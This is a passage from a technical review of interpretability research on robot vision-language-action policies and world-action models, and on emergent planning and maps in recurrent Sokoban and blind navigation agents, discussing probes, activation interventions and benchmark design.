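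They also compared the evolved state with the summaries of the present scene and of the scene one chunk later. With ordinary training, its average cosine similarity was 0.998 with the present summary and 0.646 with the future one, so it was almost a copy of the present. With next-chunk training, the averages were 0.965 and 0.942. Yang and colleagues see this as a shift towards the future, but part of the change must come from the present and future summaries becoming more alike in AdaPolicy's representation. Because the evolved state is so close to both summaries after next-chunk training, they must also be close to each other. If the averages reflect typical cases, the similarity between the two summaries is at least 0.82 with next-chunk training and at most 0.70 with ordinary training.

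Another of their experiments comes close to the control described earlier. They gave the frozen network many different 8-step chunks for the same scene and recorded the evolved state each produced. They then picked the chunks whose evolved states were closest to that of a goal image, generated similar chunks, and repeated this 30 times before moving the robot. The robot came within 5 cm of the target in 29.5% of attempts, compared with 17.8% for the policy with ordinary training. Within 2 cm, the rates were 12.8% and 6.0%.

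All the candidates share one scene, so information about the scene alone can't rank them, and the evolved state must contain something about what each action leads to. That could be no more than the hand's position after the movement, which is again a simple sum. The method still failed in most attempts. Normally, the policy outputs one chunk without comparing candidates, and the final evolved state goes unused, although its earlier versions inside the network can influence the actions.

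### Policies trained to predict images

World-action models are trained partly to predict the future, so we have reason to expect them to represent it. *Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) compared four of them with three ordinary VLAs. Of the four, LingBot-VA predicts future images and then derives its actions from them, Cosmos Policy generates future images and actions together, and FastWAM and VLA-JEPA predict the future only during training.

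The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on each policy's activations and sorted the features into memorised, reactive and predictive ones. Their classifier uses the same kind of statistics as Swann and colleagues did, such as episode coverage, and adds three about the future. One of these, the future consistency score, measures how closely a feature's direction $d$ matches the policy's later states $y$:

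$$\text{FCS} = \text{average over active steps } t \text{ of } \max_{\delta}\, \cos(d,\, y_{t+\delta})$$

| Policy | Predicts the future | Current scene | Future | Action | Movement of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Before acting | 17.0% | 53.2% | 4.3% | 0.174 |
| Cosmos Policy | Together with actions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.017 |
| VLA-JEPA | In training only | 13.2% | 16.9% | 59.8% | 0.036 |
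| FastWAM | In training only | 4.0% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 0.673 |
| π0 | No | 0.8% | – | 0.5% | 0.814 |
| π0.5 | No | 1.2% | – | 0.8% | 0.687 |
| X-VLA | No | 0.3% | – | 0.9% | 0.736 |

*Share of active features classed as predictive in three types of activation, and how far the robot moved objects it should have left alone on LIBERO, as reported by Mai and colleagues. LingBot-VA's movement figure covers only the long tasks.*

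Almost no features of the ordinary VLAs count as predictive. This could mean that these policies don't represent the future, but only if the classifier recognises predictions well. A feature that represents the table would match later states very well simply because the table doesn't move. Another of the added statistics measures how well a feature predicts the robot's next actions, which features of a purely reactive policy can also do. Some percentages are also based on few features, such as the 59.8% for VLA-JEPA, which is about 55 of 92.

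Mai and colleagues suggest that representing the future helps explain why world-action models move the right object and leave the others alone. The table supports this only loosely. Cosmos Policy disturbed other objects least, although few of its features are predictive. FastWAM was trained to predict the future but disturbed other objects about as much as π0.5 did. The policies also differ in architecture and training data, and Mai and colleagues call their evidence associative, not causal. Predicting images also doesn't ensure that a robot follows its instruction. LingBot-VA and FastWAM nearly always reached for the original object when Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction to name another.

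Predicting the future before acting is slow. LingBot-VA typically needed 4.7 seconds per decision, while π0.5 needed 0.1 seconds. Some newer designs predict a compact summary instead of images. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) first interprets the scene and instruction, then predicts future internal states, and then computes the actions from both. Because the prediction is a separate input to the action, the missing intervention would be straightforward. Researchers could replace the prediction with one from another scene and see whether the robot's actions change to match it.

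### Whether tests can reveal physical reasoning

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that with current benchmarks nobody can verify that VLAs reason about the physical world. They divide what a policy needs to know into a semantic part $s$, such as what the objects are and what the instruction asks for, and a physical part $p$, such as mass, friction and contact. In their view, the field assumes that the semantic part is enough:

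$$\pi(a \mid s, p) \approx \pi(a \mid s)$$

Chen and colleagues reject this assumption because vision-language models are pretrained on still images and text, which don't show what happens when someone pushes or lifts an object. They conclude that more data of this kind can't supply this physical knowledge, since two cups can look identical but differ in weight.

This argument is convincing for cups that look identical. But many physical properties correlate with appearance, and a model could learn from captions that ice is slippery or lead is heavy. More importantly, a VLA is also fine-tuned on robot demonstrations, which contain the results of actions, and fine-tuning can change the vision-language part as well as the action expert. Imitation learning doesn't train the network to predict those results, so it may not learn them, but we can't tell whether it does from the limits of the pretraining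 data.

Chen and colleagues also say that current architectures have no mechanism for acquiring physical information. They do lack a dedicated mechanism, but feedback can largely make up for this. Suppose a gripper starts with a force of 2 newtons and adds 1 newton whenever it senses the cup slipping. A light cup that needs 3 newtons stops slipping after one correction, and a heavy one that needs 6 stops after four. The policy handles both cups without estimating their weight. A policy with memory can also estimate physical properties, as the humanoid did when its estimate of the stairs' slope improved with each contact.

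Their central premise is that benchmark success rates are hard to interpret. A high rate could come from understanding the task, from handling its physics well, or from test scenes that resemble the training data. Even if a policy did have physical skill, that skill could come from pretraining or from robot data. Benchmarks also contain only tasks that the robot can do, so they can't be used to test whether fine-tuning has destroyed an earlier ability to recognise impossible tasks.

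This criticism is hard to dispute for success rates on standard tasks, but it is less fair to benchmarks that change one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the instruction and objects fixed while varying the physical situation, including the objects' positions. LIBERO-PRO already does this for positions. A policy that simply repeats its training movements would not succeed there, though a failure could still come from vision rather than the control of movement. Tests that vary mass or friction would fill a larger gap.

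Their most specific proposal uses properties that people can name but cameras can't detect, such as weight. The experimenter asks for "the heavier cup" and checks separately whether the robot chooses the right cup and whether it lifts that cup successfully. The robot needs some way to find out which cup is heavier, such as lifting both. The test would distinguish a robot that misunderstands the request from one that understands it but can't carry it out.

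Chen and colleagues say that no one has yet properly tested whether VLAs have physical reasoning, though they do not claim that VLAs lack it. They also say that suitable tests need only observe behaviour. Behaviour may be enough to show that a robot copes with new weights and surfaces, but not that it predicts anything, because the gripper that responds to slipping would also pass. Measuring the force before the cup can slip would rule out that explanation, but the policy might still have learned to squeeze harder whenever the instruction includes "heavy". To find out whether a prediction determines the force, researchers would have to change the prediction inside the network while keeping the cup and the instruction the same.

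## Plans and maps inside simulated agents

Some of the best evidence that a trained network constructs plans comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent has to push every box on a grid onto a target. The agent can push one box at a time but never pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make the level impossible. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid.

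Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network for such games, in *An investigation of model-free planning*. The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square, and each update combines them with those of neighbouring squares. The version in most later studies has three layers and runs them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. The designers trained the network by reinforcement learning alone, without a built-in planner or world model, yet it solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move. This could be a sign of planning, but any recurrent network whose computation takes a while to settle might benefit in the same way.

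### Reading a plan from the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside an agent. They define an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and these sequences then influence what it does.

They trained linear probes to read two things about each square from the memory at that square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. Most squares are "never", so the researchers scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of a probe's answers that are right, $P$, with the share of true cases that it finds, $R$:

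$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

They averaged this over the five labels, so a probe that always answers "never" scores below 0.2.

| What the probe reads | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction from which the agent steps on | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Direction in which a box leaves | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

*Average F1 of probes that see one square, calculated from the results that Bush and colleagues give for each label.*

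The raw-board baseline is weak because its input is only one square. With a 3 × 3 patch it rises to 0.46 and 0.52, but probes on the same patch of the third layer reach 0.90 and 0.94. The network has therefore computed where boxes will go and stored this information at the squares they will cross. As with the probes for future states in VLAs, this doesn't yet show that the network uses the information.

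### A small board by hand

The following board shows why an agent would need a plan. Everything outside it is wall.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | floor | floor | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| Row 2 | floor | floor | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| Row 3 | agent | box A | target | floor | box B | target |
| Row 4 | floor | floor | wall | wall | wall | wall |

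*An invented board, similar to levels that Bush and colleagues built.*

If the agent steps right, it pushes box A onto the nearest target, but box A then blocks the corridor and the agent can never get behind box B to push it. The agent should instead go down and right, push A up into row 2, walk into the corridor and push B onto its target. It can then walk around to row 1, push A back down to row 3, and push it right onto the first target. This takes 17 moves.

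In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their DRC with a reward of 1 for each box placed, 10 for finishing and −0.1 per move. On this board, the full solution earns 2 + 10 − 1.7 = 10.3. The quick push earns 0.9 immediately, but if the agent then wanders until the 120-move limit, its total is 1 − 12 = −11.

Suppose the plan grows backwards from box B by one square per tick:

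| Tick | New step in the agent's path | Plan for box A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enter column 5 from the left, pushing B | Right, onto the nearest target |
| 2 | Enter column 4 from the left | Right, onto the nearest target |
| 3 | Enter column 3 from the left | Conflict: A would block column 3 |
| 4 | Enter column 2 from below, pushing A | Up, out of the way |

*A simplified trace of how a plan could form on this board.*

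An agent that had to move after two ticks would block the corridor. If the corridor were four squares longer, the conflict would appear four ticks later.

Bush and colleagues tested this prediction on levels with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. They gave the agent thinking steps, in which it sees the board and computes but cannot move. The agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively to solve at least half of the levels of each length. Each thinking step contains three ticks, so the plan grows by roughly four squares in three ticks. The link between corridor length and thinking time is much better evidence of planning than a general benefit from extra time, because a memory that only needed time to settle would have no obvious reason to take longer for a longer corridor. As in the trace, the decoded plans for the longest corridors first led straight into the box, then changed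 once the path from the far end had reached the entrance.

### Searching from both ends

Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two parts meet. Suppose a box needs six pushes in a straight line. A plan that starts with only the first push and adds one push per tick takes five ticks to complete, while a plan that starts with the first and last pushes and grows by one push per tick from each end takes two. Sokoban suits this method because the boxes and targets are obvious places to start. In the decoded plans, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several routes often grew at once.

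The network also revised plans that would have failed. In some levels it first assigned two boxes to the same target, then reassigned one. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route after the first move, the network formed a new route around it, which it could not have done by following a stored plan. It was less reliable at noticing improvements. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, it switched to that route in only three of five examples. The researchers suspect that it treats some plans as finished and stops searching.

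The researchers designed the levels in these examples to make the plans easy to see, and the comparison with bidirectional search is based on how the decoded arrows develop. Changing the arrows provides stronger evidence that they matter.

### Making the agent follow another plan

A probe has a direction $w_k$ for each label $k$. To write a label into the plan at square $(x, y)$, Bush and colleagues added this direction to the memory $g$ at that square:

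$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers wrote "never" along the short route and a direction on only the first square of the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

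| Layer changed | Agent's path | Random directions | Box's route | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

*Success rates reported by Bush and colleagues. The random directions had a similar length to the trained ones.*

Here the researchers supplied only one step of the long route and the network computed the rest, whereas the activations replayed in the last layers of π0.5 supplied the whole movement. The decoded plan also changed, which suggests that the agent took the long route because it had formed a different plan. However, part of the effect came from the "never" labels, which closed the short route. Without them, the interventions succeeded less often, especially for the agent's own path.

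Bush and colleagues also tried an intervention in place of thinking time, using 200 corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. On the invented board, their edit would write "the agent will step here from the left" at the corridor's entrance, which is what the search would find at tick 3. With edits like this, the agent first moved the box out of the way and solved levels it otherwise failed. These edits worked well in the second layer, but writing the box's new direction there worked no better than writing random directions. The researchers infer that the network detects conflicts between plans in or just after that layer.

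Changing a plan is harder in ordinary levels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's memory at about 24,000 moments from a difficult set, changing only the square where the box or agent currently stood. Edits to a box's direction produced the requested move 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted, as long as the push didn't obviously ruin the level. Edits to the agent's direction succeeded 7.1% and 20.7% of the time by the same two measures. They suggest that edits failed because the plan at the other squares still contradicted them. Bush and colleagues had changed several squares and repeated the changes at every move, which could explain much of the difference in success. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one.

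### Walking in circles to gain time

An agent that benefits from more time to think should try to get it, even though every move reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, usually starting within the first five moves. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels.

If the cycles give the network time to plan, forced thinking steps should make them unnecessary. Adding six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In a second test, the researchers waited until the agent was about to start a cycle and gave it as many thinking steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 moves, so it usually needed only the extra time.

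They also report that plans improve faster during cycles, by 0.96 points of F1 per step compared with 0.60 at other times. This is weaker evidence because plans were worse at the start of a cycle (51% compared with 68%) and so had more room to improve.

Six thinking steps raised the overall success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that the agent solved only with these steps, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. But the benefit didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. Taufeeque and colleagues also found no internal value attached to competing plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network refines one plan instead of generating several and choosing the best, whereas Bush and colleagues had described the process as a search that evaluates alternatives.

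### From the plan to the weights

A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly settles this. It found that the plan can be read without probes. The memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction, or in one of a few directions.

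To test the path channels, researchers erased what those channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels erased.

The network extends a plan through the weights between these channels. One set copies activity in the "right" channel to the next square on the right, which extends a route forwards. Another set copies it to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. Weaker weights connect channels for different directions and let the route turn. These weights encode where a push moves a box, which is part of a world model, although the network was not trained to have one.

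Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads through the same weights. Suppose a planned route runs rightward from a box at square 1 through squares 2 and 3 to a wall at square 4. The negative activity spreads from the wall back to the box, where it weakens the activity for "right" so that another direction can take over. Channels for different directions also suppress each other at the same square, so only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

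So the network can represent competing routes at once, which the 2024 study had not found. It tends to choose short routes because they connect box and target first. Unlike in a textbook search, its activity doesn't measure a route's length or cost, which may be why the earlier attempt to find a value failed. The researchers used this account to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, after which the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (including the outer walls).

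The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other trained networks, but they call their explanation partial. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning, and much of the evidence for how the parts work together comes from individual levels. Even so, these results meet the definition of a constructed plan because the network works out a sequence for the current board, revises it when a route is blocked, and acts differently when researchers change the plan. The plan is a pattern that grows and settles in the network's recurrent memory through learned dynamics.

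### A house in a blind agent's memory

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) had earlier found another useful structure, maps, in recurrent memory. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, they trained agents to reach given coordinates in virtual copies of real houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, so they had to discover walls by failing to move forwards.

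In unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes. Their average SPL, a measure of path efficiency, was 62.9%. SPL is the shortest path's length divided by the agent's path length, or zero if the agent fails. A simple wall-following algorithm scored 46%, even when told whether to turn left or right at each wall. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps.

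To look for a map, the researchers trained a separate network to draw the floor plan near the agent's path from the agent's final memory. They scored each drawing by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for drawings made from the memory of an untrained network that followed the same path. If the drawn and true areas were equal, a score of 32.5% would mean that about half of each overlapped the other. The drawings therefore contain information about the house but are far from exact, and some of their detail comes from what the drawing network learned about houses in general.

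The memory-transplant test is more informative. After an agent had reached its goal, the researchers copied its memory into a second agent, which had been trained with such transplants and started from the same point as the first. The second agent reached the goal with an SPL of 85.0%, often by shortcuts that the first agent hadn't taken. This was 22 points higher than the first agent's SPL, but only 13 points higher than when the second agent started with an empty memory. The other 9 points must come from something else, perhaps the second agent's own training.

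The transplant helped just as much when the second agent had to travel from the goal back to the start. A recorded list of movements wouldn't help with the return trip, so the memory must contain information about the space. The transplant happens only once, unlike an injection at every step, and the second agent then acts on its own observations. But that agent learned to use transplanted memories, so the test is better evidence of what the memory contains than of how the first agent used it. Having a map also doesn't mean that an agent plans, and these experiments don't show that it compares routes before it moves.

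The map may also depend on the agents being blind. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated the decoding with agents that had a depth camera, they found no conclusive evidence of a map. They suspect that agents that can see solve the task in simpler ways. Some later navigation models, such as *FutureNav*, are explicitly trained to predict what comes next, so finding a prediction inside them is weaker evidence about what training on navigation alone produces.

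### What could carry over to robots

Sokoban favours planning in ways that most robot tasks don't. The agent sees the whole board, each move has an exact result, and a hasty push can make the level unsolvable. A robot that misses a cup can usually look again and retry, so it can rely more on feedback and less on planning ahead. Training also differs, because most manipulation policies imitate people who have already decided what to do first, and a policy can copy that decision without looking ahead.

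The lack of memory between action chunks is a smaller obstacle, because a plan only has to last until the policy chooses an action. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrent memory. It may be harder to find the plan in a robot policy. Each square of the board has a matching position in DRC's memory, so the researchers knew where to look, but a VLA has no such grid for the places an arm might go.

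The experiments on OpenVLA, AdaPolicy and π0.5 provide only part of the evidence needed to show that robot policies plan. None of them tests whether a policy adjusts earlier steps in a sequence to suit a change in a later one. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

Researchers could adapt the corridor levels to run such a test on a robot. Suppose an arm has to put a jar at the back of a narrow shelf and a tin at the front. If it places the tin first, the jar no longer fits past it. The demonstrations should include many layouts but not the tested one, so that the policy can't copy the order. Researchers could then look for activations that encode where the jar will go and change them to encode a different, open shelf. A policy that plans should then be free to start with the tin, even though the camera image and the instruction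 haven't changed.

For policies that generate actions from noise, researchers could also vary the number of denoising rounds, which is the counterpart to thinking time. More rounds can make any action more accurate, so a general improvement would be weak evidence of planning. Stronger evidence would be that scenes where an early mistake matters many steps later need more rounds than scenes that require equally precise movements but where early mistakes have no such delayed effect.
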